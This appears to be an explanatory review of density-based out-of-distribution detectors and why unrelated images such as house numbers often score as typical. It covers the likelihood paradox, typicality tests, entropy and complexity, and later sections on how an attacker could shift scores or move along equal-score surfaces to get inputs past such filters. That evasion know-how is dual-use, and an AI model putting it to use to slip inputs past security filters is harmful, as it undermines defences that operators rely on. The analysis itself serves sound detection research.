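# Can density-based out-of-distribution detectors be evaded by transformations that keep inputs typical?

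## What does a density-based detector measure, and when is an input typical?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than a machine-learning system's training data. For a system trained on photographs of animals and vehicles, a picture of a house number is OOD, while a new photograph of a horse from the original collection is in-distribution. A density-based detector uses a generative model, a neural network that has learned the probability distribution of the training data. The model gives each input a probability density, and the detector flags the input if that density is unusual. Such a detector can miss OOD inputs because many of them have an ordinary density, and some changes to an input can move its density into the ordinary range.

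Neural networks often fail with high confidence on data unlike their training data. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, give healthcare as an example of a field where this limits deployment. A system that recognises unfamiliar data could abstain or pass the case to a human expert. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, add autonomous driving, and note that nobody can realistically list every anomaly in advance. Generative models are therefore appealing because they need only ordinary data, with no examples of anomalies.

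### From a generative model to a score

Maximum-likelihood training adjusts a generative model to maximise the average log-density of the training examples. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that this is the same as minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the data to the model, a measure of mismatch that becomes infinite if the model gives zero density to a region where real data occur. The calculation uses no OOD inputs, so density away from the training data stays low only because the total over the input space must equal one. An input's log-likelihood score is the logarithm of its density, and the NLL is the negative of that score.

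Four families of model supply most of the scores:

- A normalizing flow is an invertible network that maps each input x to a latent vector z = f(x) of the same size, where z follows a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. It gives an exact density.
- An autoregressive model predicts each pixel or word from the ones before it. The log-density is the sum of the logs of these conditional predictions, and it too is exact, because the model computes every term directly.
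- A variational autoencoder compresses an input into a code and reconstructs the input from it. The exact density would require an integral over all possible codes, so training maximises a lower bound on the log-density instead.
- A diffusion model learns to undo the gradual addition of noise. Here too the exact value is out of reach during training, and *Generative Models* (2026) derives the lower bound that takes its place.

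Diffusion models offer a second way to compute a score. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) converts a trained diffusion model into a deterministic flow and computes the log-density by solving a differential equation, with an unbiased random estimate for the term that takes the most computation. In practice the result is usually approximate because the learned network and the numerical solution are both approximate, according to *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026). If the score is a lower bound instead, the bound may be tighter for some inputs than for others, so two inputs can have different scores even when their densities are the same.

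Flows dominate the research on evasion because their density has an explicit formula:

$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log \lvert \det J_f(x) \rvert$$

Here $p_Z$ is the density of the latent vectors and $J_f(x)$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of f at x. Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), in *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*, explain the formula by the conservation of probability. Take a tiny region of volume V around x. The flow carries it to a tiny region around z, whose volume is $\lvert \det J_f(x) \rvert \cdot V$, since the determinant is the local ratio of volumes. An input falls in the region around x exactly when its latent vector falls in the region around z, so both regions hold the same probability:

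$$p(x) \cdot V = p_Z(f(x)) \cdot \lvert \det J_f(x) \rvert \cdot V$$

Cancelling V and taking logarithms gives the formula.

For a one-dimensional example, suppose x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The flow f(x) = 10x turns x into a standard normal variable. At x = 0 the latent density is 0.399 and the stretching factor is 10, so p(0) = 3.99. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) builds its account of the formula on the fact that density is probability per unit of length, area or volume. A density can exceed 1 because a very small volume can contain a lot of probability. Log-likelihood scores can therefore be positive, and for images they are often in the thousands.

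The term $\log p_Z(f(x))$ measures where the latent vector $z = f(x)$ lands. For a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions it equals $-\tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z \rVert^2$, so it depends only on the length of $z$. The term $\log \lvert \det J_f(x) \rvert$ measures how much the flow expands volume around $x$. An input can therefore have a high score because it lands near the origin of the latent space or because the flow greatly expands volume around it, and the detector uses only the sum of the two terms.

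Real flows chain many simple steps, whose log-determinants add up. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) studies coupling layers, in which each step leaves part of the input unchanged and uses that part to compute a shift and a scale for the rest. The log-determinant is then the sum of the log-scales, so these models take little compute to evaluate. Continuous flows, such as the one Bomatter and colleagues use, replace the chain with a differential equation and the sum with an integral. Image pixels take whole-number values, and a flow could inflate its score without limit by concentrating density on exactly those values. To prevent this, practitioners add uniform noise to every pixel, so the same image produces a slightly different latent vector and score on each pass.

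### The one-sided rule

Besides a score, a detector needs a rule for deciding which inputs to flag. Le Lan and Dinh point out that infinitely many regions contain, say, 95% of a distribution, and that any of them could serve as the set of inputs to accept. Density scoring, which they attribute to Christopher Bishop's 1990s work on validating neural networks, accepts the region where the density is highest and flags x if log p(x) < τ. The operator can choose the threshold τ on held-out in-distribution data to keep the false-alarm rate tolerable.

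*FlowGuard* (Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to protect intrusion detection systems, classifiers that look for attacks in the network traffic of energy infrastructure. An attacker can send such a classifier many synthetic queries, train a copy on the answers, and use the copy to design traffic that the original will miss. FlowGuard places a continuous flow in front of the classifier and blocks any query whose log-density falls below a threshold τ, taken from the lower tail of legitimate queries. The experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, rather than network traffic. In an example with ten queries and τ = 5,000, the five legitimate images scored between about 8,479 and 16,886, and the five synthetic ones between about −1,504 and −1,349.

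The gap is wide, but it only helps the operator detect queries that score too low. The same filter would accept a query with a log-density of 50,000, far above any legitimate query in the example. Schwarzer and colleagues know that OOD data can score higher than training data, as images of house numbers do under many models trained on CIFAR-10, and they treat the direction of the test as something to calibrate for each application.

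### Why the densest input is not a normal one

In high dimensions, a model practically never produces the inputs with the highest density. One example is a standard Gaussian in 768 dimensions, the number of values in a 16-by-16 colour image. Its log-density at z is $-384 \log 2\pi - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z \rVert^2$, which is −705.7 at the centre, where the density is highest. For a random sample, $\lVert z \rVert^2$ is a sum of 768 squared standard normal variables, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so it has mean 768 and variance 1,536. The log-density of a random sample therefore has mean −705.7 − 384 = −1,089.7 and standard deviation $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{1536} \approx 19.6$. The log-density at the centre is almost twenty standard deviations above that mean.

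Samples from a 768-dimensional standard Gaussian have a length of √768 ≈ 27.7, give or take 0.7, so they form a thin shell around an almost empty interior. The density falls with the radius r as $e^{-r^2/2}$, but the volume available at that radius grows as $r^{767}$, and the product of the two peaks at about 27.7. The centre is about 10^167 times as dense as a point on the shell, but so little volume surrounds it that samples almost never land there.

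In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) observed a similar effect in trained networks. Under a model of FashionMNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, the all-black image had the highest density of any input tested, yet nobody had seen the model generate one. They conjectured that the same effect explains why unrelated datasets can receive higher densities than the training data. Other researchers dispute this explanation.

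Information theory describes the shell as an example of a typical set. Let H be the entropy of the distribution, which is the average NLL of its own samples. An input x is typical, with tolerance ε, if

$$\lvert -\log p(x) - H \rvert \le \epsilon$$

The classical definition of typicality applies to long sequences of independent draws and averages the NLL over the sequence. A theorem guarantees that a long enough sequence is almost certain to be typical. A single high-dimensional input can be treated as a sequence, with each coordinate as one draw, if its coordinates are independent, as they are in the Gaussian. *SCOPED* (2025) adopts the single-input version and defines an OOD point as one that is not typical.

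For the Gaussian the condition reduces to $\tfrac{1}{2}\lvert 768 - \lVert z \rVert^2 \rvert \le \epsilon$. A tolerance of about 50 accepts 99% of samples. A one-sided rule with the same false-alarm rate has its threshold near −1,137. The two rules disagree about everything well inside the shell:

| Latent vector | Length | Log-density | Distance from average | One-sided rule | Two-sided rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
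| Centre | 0 | −705.7 | 384 | accept | flag |
| Average-length sample, halved | 13.9 | −801.7 | 288 | accept | flag |
| Average-length sample | 27.7 | −1,089.7 | 0 | accept | accept |
| Average-length sample, doubled | 55.4 | −2,241.7 | 1,152 | flag | flag |

The disputed interior makes up less than one part in 10^40 of the volume that the one-sided rule accepts, so a point chosen uniformly from that volume would essentially never fall there. But unfamiliar inputs are not uniform random points, and an adversary can deliberately target the interior.

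### How the typicality test works

Nalisnick and colleagues turned the definition into a test for a batch of M inputs, where M may be 1. The test statistic is the distance between the average NLL of the batch and the entropy:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \left\lvert \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - H \right\rvert$$

The detector flags the batch if this number exceeds a threshold. Neither H nor the threshold has a closed form for a neural network, so the test estimates both from data. It uses the average NLL of the training set for H. To set the threshold, Nalisnick and colleagues held out 5,000 in-distribution inputs from training, drew 50 random batches of size M from them with replacement, and computed the statistic for each batch. The threshold is the 99% quantile of those 50 values, which is at or near the largest. This is a coarse estimate of a 1% error rate, though they report that more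 resampling did not change the results markedly. These steps happen before deployment, so testing a new batch only requires computing its log-densities and averaging them.

The choice of H can change the test's result. By definition, H is the model's entropy, which can be estimated from the model's own samples. Nalisnick and colleagues compared this estimate with the training average, using Glow, a normalizing flow, trained on FashionMNIST. The test flagged every 25-image batch from NotMNIST, a set of pictures of letters, when H was the training average, but none when H was estimated from the model's samples. So in practice the test checks whether a batch scores like the training data, which is not quite the same as checking whether it lies in the model's typical set.

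Either version has a logical gap. The theorem about typical sets implies that samples from the model almost always land in its typical set, but not that every input in that set came from the model. Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their test is consistent, meaning that it catches a different distribution once batches are large enough, unless that distribution's typical set lies inside the model's. The higher the model's entropy, the larger its typical set can be, and the more room there is for such cases. A typicality-preserving transformation exploits this gap because it leaves the input with a score in the usual range for in-distribution data, even if the input is strange in other ways.

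Real image collections also don't concentrate in a thin shell as a Gaussian does. CIFAR-10 contains both plain pictures with very high density and busy ones with very low density, so a detector has to accept a broad band of densities. When Bomatter and colleagues ranked CIFAR-10 and house-number images by the single-input typicality score, the most anomalous were simple CIFAR-10 pictures with constant backgrounds, even though these are in-distribution.

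### Single inputs, batches and AUROC

A detector can test one input at a time (point detection) or a batch together (group detection). Batches help because averages fluctuate less than single scores. In the 768-dimensional example, a change that shifts every log-density by 20 moves a single input by about one standard deviation, so the test will usually miss it. The average of 25 inputs has a standard deviation of only 3.9, so the same shift is about five standard deviations and easy to detect. Using a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, Nalisnick and colleagues flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten, with about 1% false alarms.

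The gain depends on knowing which inputs belong together. Kirichenko and colleagues object that in most applications inputs do not arrive in batches that are wholly in-distribution or wholly OOD. Deviations can also cancel in the average, so a batch passes if half its members score 200 too high and the other half 200 too low. An adversary can also split a group of queries across clients. Schwarzer and colleagues compared FlowGuard, which scores each query separately, with PRADA, a defence that examines the pattern of queries from each client. Against the query generator MAZE, PRADA caught 84% of the attack queries when they came from one client and none when the attacker spread them over 100 clients. FlowGuard caught 96.5% in both cases.

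Most comparisons between detectors use the AUROC, the probability that a random OOD input gets a more anomalous score than a random in-distribution one. Random guessing gives 50%, and a value below that means the ranking is reversed. In experiments by Bomatter and colleagues, a continuous flow trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 10.5% on images of house numbers with the one-sided score, so the house number got the less anomalous score in about nine out of ten pairs. The single-input typicality score raised the AUROC to 79.0%.

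AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a deployed detector uses only one. Against a second query generator, DisGUIDE, FlowGuard had an AUROC of 100% but still blocked 17% of legitimate queries because its threshold was higher than necessary. AUROC is also an average over a fixed set of test inputs, while an adversary needs only the input they care about to pass. A high AUROC therefore doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch inputs chosen to evade it.

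### Who alters the input, and to what end

A detector's scores sometimes shift without anyone intending harm, because a new camera, a compression step or a brightness correction has altered the data. An adversary who uploads an image or sends a query can deliberately change it before it reaches the detector, but cannot change the generative model, its training data or the threshold.

Attackers vary widely in what they know. The attacker in *FlowGuard* sees only the classifier's final output, "attack" or "benign", and has none of the training data. A better-equipped attacker may have a copy of the generative model, and can then compute the score of any candidate input and use the score's gradient to find which small changes would raise or lower it. An attacker may even succeed knowing only the general type of detector, by applying a change that tends to bring scores into the normal range for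 models of that type.

The altered input must also still serve its purpose. Otherwise evasion is trivial, since anyone can replace a suspicious image with a genuine in-distribution one, which the detector would be right to accept. A disguised picture of a house number should still show the house number, an image built to fool a classifier should still fool it, and a query meant to help steal a model should still reveal something about that model. Each requirement narrows the set of usable changes, and a detector may be safe against inputs with one purpose but vulnerable to those with another.

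Schwarzer and colleagues attribute the low scores to the design of MAZE and DisGUIDE, which build queries to extract information without accounting for density. They concede that an attacker who optimised against the density model could shrink the gap, and they leave that case to future work. FlowGuard's detection rates were therefore measured against attacks that were not designed to keep queries typical.

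## Why can unrelated data pass without being altered?

Some unrelated data get past a density-based detector unaltered. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a flow model, on CIFAR-10 and then scored SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The house numbers got higher densities than the animals and vehicles in the training data, so a detector that flags only low densities would accept almost all of them. Yet a model trained on CIFAR-10 never seems to produce a house number when sampled. Researchers still disagree about the reason, which matters for evasion because an attacker wants to know which features of an image affect the score.

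### The reversal

The 2018 experiments measured scores in bits per dimension, which is the NLL in bits divided by the number of values in the image. A lower figure means a higher density. Held-out CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 and house numbers 2.389. The difference is about one bit for each of 3,072 values, so the average log-density of the house numbers was about 2,290 higher in the natural-log units used so far. A second Glow, trained on the clothing pictures of FashionMNIST, averaged 2.958 on new clothing pictures and 1.833 on the handwritten digits of MNIST.

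Nalisnick and colleagues ruled out several simple causes. A few outliers could not explain the result, because the whole histogram of house-number scores lay to the right of the CIFAR-10 histogram. The same reversal appeared in an autoregressive model, a variational autoencoder, and the averaged likelihoods of five separately trained Glows. It was present throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have helped. Choi and Jang independently reported the same result for Glow that year.

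The reversal runs in one direction only. Kirichenko and colleagues measured the AUROC of the one-sided score for Glow and for RealNVP, an older flow that also uses coupling layers:

| Trained on | Tested against | RealNVP | Glow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | 6.0% | 5.5% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 99.1% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST (digits) | 10.8% | 13.3% |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 99.99% | 99.96% |
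| CIFAR-10 | CelebA (celebrity faces) | 56.0% | 52.9% |

A model trained on house numbers easily distinguishes CIFAR-10 images from its training data. Faces cause a different kind of failure. They don't score clearly higher or lower than CIFAR-10 images, so ranking by score separates the two at close to chance level.

These figures date from 2018 and 2020, but the problem persists in newer work. The continuous flow that Bomatter and colleagues trained in 2026 shows the same reversal, and Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, still start from a Glow that fails on the same pair. However, researchers now know more about how to produce or remove the reversal.

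### How entropy enters the ranking

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, point out that part of every average score has nothing to do with the model. Let P be the source of the training data, Q the source of the unrelated data, and $p_\theta$ the model's density. If q is the density of Q, then for any input x

$$\log p_\theta(x) = \log q(x) - \log \frac{q(x)}{p_\theta(x)}$$

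Now average both sides over inputs from Q. The first term on the right becomes −H(Q), the negative entropy of Q, and the second becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from Q to the model, with a minus sign:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta] = -H(Q) - \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

The same steps work for P. Subtracting one equation from the other gives the expected gap between in-distribution and unrelated scores:

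$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta] = H(Q) - H(P) + \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p_\theta) - \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

The detector works only if this gap is positive. Training makes KL(P‖p_θ) small, and KL(Q‖p_θ) is large if the model fits the unrelated data poorly, which is the mismatch the detector is meant to detect. But if Q has much lower entropy than P, the entropy terms can outweigh the divergence terms and make the gap negative.

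Suppose every coordinate of P is an independent standard normal variable, the model p_θ matches P exactly, and Q differs only in having a standard deviation of 0.5. Per coordinate, H(P) is 1.419, H(Q) is 0.726 and KL(Q‖p_θ) is 0.318. Q's expected negative log-likelihood minus P's is therefore 0.726 − 1.419 + 0.318 = −0.375, so the unrelated data receive a higher log-likelihood on average even with a perfect model.

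A reversal in average scores does not guarantee that most single inputs are misranked, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to bound the probability of misranking. If inputs from Q score μ higher on average, and the difference between one random score from each source has variance σ², then the input from Q scores higher with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ². In the Gaussian example with d coordinates, μ is 0.375d and σ² is 0.531d, so the bound is about 1 − 3.8/d. It guarantees nothing for three coordinates, but the minimum probability is 62% for ten, 96% for a hundred and 99.9% for 3,072.

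The 2018 figures allow a rough estimate of the same terms for real images. A Glow trained on SVHN averaged 2.057 bits per dimension on new images of house numbers. A model's average NLL can't fall below the entropy of the data, so the entropy of SVHN is at most about 2.06. The CIFAR-10 model averaged 2.389 on the same images, so its divergence from SVHN is at least 0.33 bits per dimension. If both models fit their own data well, the entropy of CIFAR-10 exceeds that of SVHN by roughly 3.464 − 2.057 ≈ 1.41 bits per dimension. The CIFAR-10 model's NLL on house numbers is about a thousand bits per image higher than the SVHN model's, but the difference in entropy is about four times as large.

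That estimate depends on how well each model fits. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure the terms themselves, because entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions. Kim and Yoon instead tested the idea by adding Gaussian noise to the house numbers, which raises their entropy, and leaving the CIFAR-10 images unchanged. As the standard deviation of the noise rose from 0.001 to 0.02, Glow's AUROC rose from very low to almost 100%, with most of the increase occurring by about 0.01. This is good evidence that the score is sensitive to small changes in randomness. The test doesn't completely isolate entropy, because noise also makes the images less like the training data and so may raise the divergence too.

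### Simple images score higher

Entropy is a property of a whole distribution, but a detector usually evaluates one image at a time. The nearest equivalent for a single image is its complexity, which researchers measure by compressing the file. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) found in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* that simpler images tend to get higher likelihoods. One of their experiments, which *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) summarises, starts from random noise and repeatedly averages neighbouring pixels, enlarging the result each time to keep the size constant. This makes the image smoother without adding any object to it.

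The most systematic test is by Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*. They defined an image's complexity as the length of its JPEG2000 file in bits per dimension, and built two sets of images whose complexity they could control: noise averaged over windows 1 to 32 pixels wide, and CIFAR-10 images made simpler by averaging or more complex by adding noise. They scored both sets with five flow architectures trained on CIFAR-10.

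In all ten combinations of architecture and image set, simpler images landed in denser parts of the latent space, which means closer to the origin for the four architectures with a Gaussian latent distribution. In the three architectures that can expand volume by different amounts for different inputs, the volume term also rose as images became simpler. So both terms of the flow's formula raise the score of a simple image. Osada and colleagues explain why simpler images land closer to the origin with an inequality that links complexity to the probability around a latent vector. They derive it only for Gaussian data and otherwise support it with experiments, so the pattern is better supported than their explanation of it.

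The reversal also occurs when the volume term is the same for every input. Nalisnick and colleagues trained a version of Glow with this property, and house numbers still scored higher than the CIFAR-10 training images. For this model they approximated the expected gap using only the means and variances of the pixels. The two datasets have similar means, but house numbers vary less. Summed over the image, their pixel variances in the three colour channels were 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. As a result, the approximation gives house numbers the higher likelihood whatever the network's weights are. Nalisnick and colleagues write that SVHN, the house-number dataset, "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The calculation is a second-order expansion around one point, and Osada and colleagues object that it ignores how much the latent density and the volume term differ between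 datasets in practice.

Complexity alone can't distinguish CIFAR-10 from CelebA, because their compressed sizes overlap. And although the score varies with complexity, that doesn't explain how a network trained only on CIFAR-10 can score a smooth image of something else so well.

### Flows predict pixels from their neighbours

Kirichenko and colleagues looked for the answer in the coupling layers, where the network that computes the shift and scale is not given the pixels that the layer will change. A large scale raises the volume term, but it also multiplies whatever remains of these hidden pixels after the shift. If much remains, the latent vector ends up far from the origin, where density is low. A large scale therefore raises the overall likelihood only if the shift has almost cancelled the hidden pixels, so training in effect pushes the network to predict them.

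In these flows the hidden pixels often form a checkerboard, so every hidden pixel has visible neighbours. Neighbouring pixels in most photographs have similar colours. A network trained only on clothing can therefore fill in the hidden pixels of a handwritten digit, and the visualisations by Kirichenko and colleagues show that it does this about as accurately as it does for clothing. The scales were largest in plain backgrounds and big patches of one colour, where prediction is easiest. This is one reason why house numbers, with their smooth surfaces, score so well.

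Hiding the neighbours is not enough to stop this. With the whole top or bottom half of the image hidden, the first layer predicted the hidden half poorly, but later layers predicted it almost perfectly, even on digits. The first layer had encoded information about the visible half in the hidden half, and the next layer used that information.

They then restricted the networks that compute shift and scale by forcing their internal signal through a narrow bottleneck. With a bottleneck of 50 or 10 dimensions, a flow trained on FashionMNIST scored clothing well above digits. The bottleneck also improved a flow trained on faces but didn't remove the reversal, as house numbers still scored slightly higher than faces. These results support the explanation by showing that changing how the model processes pixels can change the ranking.

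Osada and colleagues note that autoregressive models, which have no coupling layers, show the same reversal, so the architecture of flows cannot be the whole cause. This objection may be weaker than it looks, because an autoregressive model also predicts each pixel from others and could learn the same general-purpose ways of doing so. Kirichenko and colleagues only hypothesise that their findings extend to other kinds of flow.

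These explanations are more compatible than the disagreements among researchers suggest. The lower the entropy or complexity of the unrelated data, the larger KL(Q‖p_θ) must be for that data to rank below the in-distribution data. Generic pixel prediction is a plausible reason the divergence stays too small.

### Does the true distribution contain house numbers?

The deeper disagreement is about whether even a perfect model of CIFAR-10 could assign higher density to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. It could if the typical-set explanation of Nalisnick and colleagues is right, because house numbers would then resemble the centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian, which is dense but almost never sampled. The remedy would be a two-sided test, which rejects inputs whose density is unusually high as well as those whose density is unusually low.

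Osada and colleagues found that the latent vectors of house numbers cluster around 55.4 from the origin, the same distance as those of CIFAR-10. This is the typical distance for 3,072 dimensions (√3072 ≈ 55.4), and an input from the dense interior should lie well inside it. A test based on the latent vector's length had an AUROC of 47.9%, slightly worse than chance. They think the match is a coincidence, because unfamiliarity pushes house numbers outwards, simplicity pulls them inwards, and the two effects happen to cancel. The finding counts against the idea that house numbers sit near the centre of the latent Gaussian. It doesn't rule out a two-sided test on the full log-density, which includes the volume term and did much better in the experiments by Bomatter and colleagues.

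In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) reject the typical-set explanation and attribute the failures to the models. They argue that nobody would expect to draw an image of a house number from the true CIFAR-10 distribution, even with infinitely many draws. The true density of such images is therefore zero, and any positive density a model assigns them is an estimation error.

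A model can assign higher probability to unrelated images than to genuine ones and still generate good images. In the paper's example, the true distribution spreads its probability evenly over 1,000,000 images, and the unrelated source contains 10,000 others. If a model moves 1% of the total probability to the unrelated images, each of them has probability 0.000001, while each genuine image has 0.00000099. But 99% of samples are still genuine, and the average log-likelihood of genuine images drops only from −13.8155 to −13.8256. With 100 unrelated images, moving 0.01% is enough, and the average drops by only about 0.0001. A developer who checks samples and held-out likelihood would see nothing wrong.

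Kirichenko and colleagues prove a related result for continuous densities. For any bounded density, training set and finite list of unrelated images, there is another density that agrees with the first on every training image but is arbitrarily high on the unrelated ones. This is possible because the regions around a finite number of points can be made small enough to need very little probability. Maximum likelihood alone cannot distinguish between the two densities. They also successfully trained flows to lower the likelihood of house numbers while keeping that of CIFAR-10 high. Zhang and colleagues did the same with an autoregressive model without reducing the likelihood of CIFAR-10. So there are models that don't assign higher likelihood to house numbers than to CIFAR-10, but ordinary training doesn't find them. However, a flow trained to reject house numbers gave faces about the same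 scores as CIFAR-10, and a flow trained to reject faces did the same with house numbers.

The estimation-error argument depends on the two sources having disjoint supports, so that no image can come from both. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this cannot be tested. If the supports are disjoint, a perfect model gives every house number zero density, and density-based detection works perfectly. In the entropy equation, KL(Q‖p_θ) is then infinite and outweighs any difference in entropy. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept this and conclude that poor fit may be part of the problem. If the supports overlap, no detector can be free of errors, and a perfect model may do worse than a flawed one.

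Zhang and colleagues demonstrated that last possibility by treating a trained Glow as the true distribution, so its density was known exactly. They trained a second Glow on 40,000 samples from the first. On faces, the true density had an AUROC of 96% and the imperfect copy had 98%.

They also consider the typical set an arbitrary boundary between normal and anomalous data. In long sequences of ones and zeros where each digit is a one with probability 75%, the all-ones sequence is the most probable, but it lies outside the typical set, which holds sequences with about 75% ones. Replacing one typical sequence with the all-ones sequence gives a set of the same size and slightly higher probability, but flagging everything outside this new set would flag an ordinary sequence as anomalous. The typical set's high probability and small volume are therefore not enough to justify flagging everything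 outside it.

Experiments can't settle the dispute while the true density of CIFAR-10 is unknown. The dispute matters little to someone trying to get an image past an existing detector, because both sides agree that the models in use assign ordinary or high densities to out-of-distribution images.

### Why tables rarely show the reversal

Most of this evidence comes from images. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested two tabular physics datasets, with 15 and 50 features, treating one class as OOD each time. AUROC ranged from 71% to 88%, with no reversal. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) compared a simple flow with 13 other detectors on 47 tabular datasets. The flow had the best average AUROC, 85.8%, and fell below 50% on only one dataset, yeast, where it reached 46.5%. Eight of the other 13 detectors also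 fell below 50% on yeast, so the dataset seems to be difficult for detectors in general.

To separate true reversals from datasets that are simply hard, Kim and colleagues count a failure only if most rivals beat the flow and each of those wins exceeds a set margin, at least 0.3 in the main analysis. This rule is lenient, since a single narrow win by a rival keeps a dataset from counting as a failure. But the largest lead any rival had on any dataset was 0.166, so using the widest win instead of the narrowest changes nothing. The plain count of one dataset in 47 is more persuasive than the rule, though it may make all the methods look somewhat better than they are, because the researchers chose each method's settings by its average AUROC on these same datasets.

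They give two reasons for the difference. One is that most of the tables have fewer than 100 features, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. They prove that the lower bound on the expected gap falls in proportion to the number of dimensions if the entropy advantage of Q outweighs the divergence and the features are independent. The Gaussian example above behaves this way, with a drop of 0.375 per coordinate. A second version of the theorem allows features to depend on each other within separate blocks.

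To test the effect of dimension on images, they reduced each picture to a smaller number of nearly independent components and trained RealNVP on those. For CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with more classes, against house numbers, AUROC rose from 8.4% with 1,024 components to 34.9% with 30. For faces against house numbers, it rose from 12.1% to 47.1%. Fewer dimensions clearly weaken the reversal. But AUROC stayed below 50% even with fewer dimensions than many tabular datasets have, so low dimension can't be the only thing protecting tabular data from the reversal.

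Their other reason is that the columns of a table are less closely related than neighbouring pixels. They used the distances between nearby points to estimate how many independent directions each dataset varies in, then divided that number by the number of features. CIFAR-10 varies in about 11 directions across its 3,072 values, a ratio of 0.4%, and none of the four image datasets exceeded 2%. Four example tabular datasets had ratios between 39% and 81%. A flow trained on columns such as age, income and blood pressure has no general rule like "copy the neighbour" that would also work on unrelated records.

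This does not prove that tabular detectors are safe from evasion, because the anomalies in these benchmarks were not chosen to fool a density model. The Gaussian calculation also applies to tables, and an attacker could deliberately lower the entropy by submitting records clustered near the average of every column.

### Which properties move the score

For images, an attacker can raise the detector's score by making the picture smoother, plainer or easier to compress, and lower it by adding noise or fine texture. Lowering the contrast, or otherwise reducing the variation in pixel values, also raises the score. The subject of the picture affects the score much less. The attacker doesn't need a copy of the detector's model, because ordinary compression software roughly indicates whether a change will raise or lower the score.

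A smooth picture may pass a one-sided detector unaltered. A two-sided test is harder to pass because the score has to fall within a band, but an attacker can adjust the score both up and down. In Kim and Yoon's noise experiment, the AUROC for house numbers rose from far below 50% to nearly 100%. At some noise level it must have crossed 50%, where a noisy house number outscores a CIFAR-10 picture about half the time. Kim and Yoon added the noise to improve detection and did not look for that level, as an attacker would.

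The averaged-noise images show how finely such a control can work. Osada and colleagues tested them with the method based on latent length, using CIFAR-10 as the training data. The test caught raw noise every time, with an AUROC of 100%, and did nearly as well on noise averaged over windows of 8 pixels or more, at 92% to 100%. The AUROC was only 57% for windows of 2 pixels and 37% for windows of 4. The 37% means that the test rated coloured blocks with no content as more typical than real CIFAR-10 photographs.

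## Which changes to an input leave its score the same?

The log-likelihood score is one number, while a 16-by-16 colour image consists of 768 numbers. Many images therefore share any given score, and an attacker can move between them without changing the score the detector uses.

### Surfaces of equal score

A level set contains all inputs with the same score. It is like a contour line on a map, which a walker can follow all the way round a hill without climbing. Fixing the score imposes one equation on 768 unknowns, so the level set is normally a curved surface with 767 dimensions. However, it can shrink to a point at a peak of the density, and it fills a whole region where the density is constant. For a smooth density, these exceptions occur at only a negligible share of score values.

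Wherever the gradient is nonzero, it points in the direction in which the score rises fastest. A very small step at right angles to it leaves the score unchanged, and in 768 dimensions there are 767 independent directions for such a step. A longer straight step leaves the level set because the surface curves. For a standard Gaussian, the level sets are spheres around the origin, and a sideways step of length δ lowers the log-density by δ²/2. A step of length 1 therefore lowers it by 0.5, which is small compared with the standard deviation of 19.6 among samples. Rescaling the vector to its original length restores the original score.

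The one-sided rule and the single-input typicality test both use only the score, so if two images have the same log-density, each rule either accepts both or flags both. A better threshold or a better estimate of the entropy H doesn't change this. The attacker doesn't need to match a score exactly, because the typicality test accepts a range of neighbouring level sets. In the 768-dimensional example, it accepts any score within about 50 of the average.

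People who work with image generators already move along level sets for other reasons. *Linear combinations of latents in generative models* (Bodin, Stere and colleagues, 2024) discusses how to blend two images by mixing their latent vectors. The midpoint of the straight line between two independent 768-dimensional samples has a length of about 19.6, whereas a typical sample has a length of about 27.7. The midpoint's log-density is about 192 above average, or almost ten standard deviations. Spherical interpolation follows an arc that keeps the length roughly constant, so the latent log-density is typical at every point along the arc, even though the two samples are about 39 apart.

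### Score, distribution and meaning

A score-preserving transformation leaves an input's density unchanged. A distribution-preserving transformation turns samples of a distribution into samples of the same distribution, but it may change an individual sample's score. Neither property guarantees that the input keeps its meaning, for example that a picture of house number 27 still shows a 27. The density model doesn't measure meaning, so somebody has to judge that separately.

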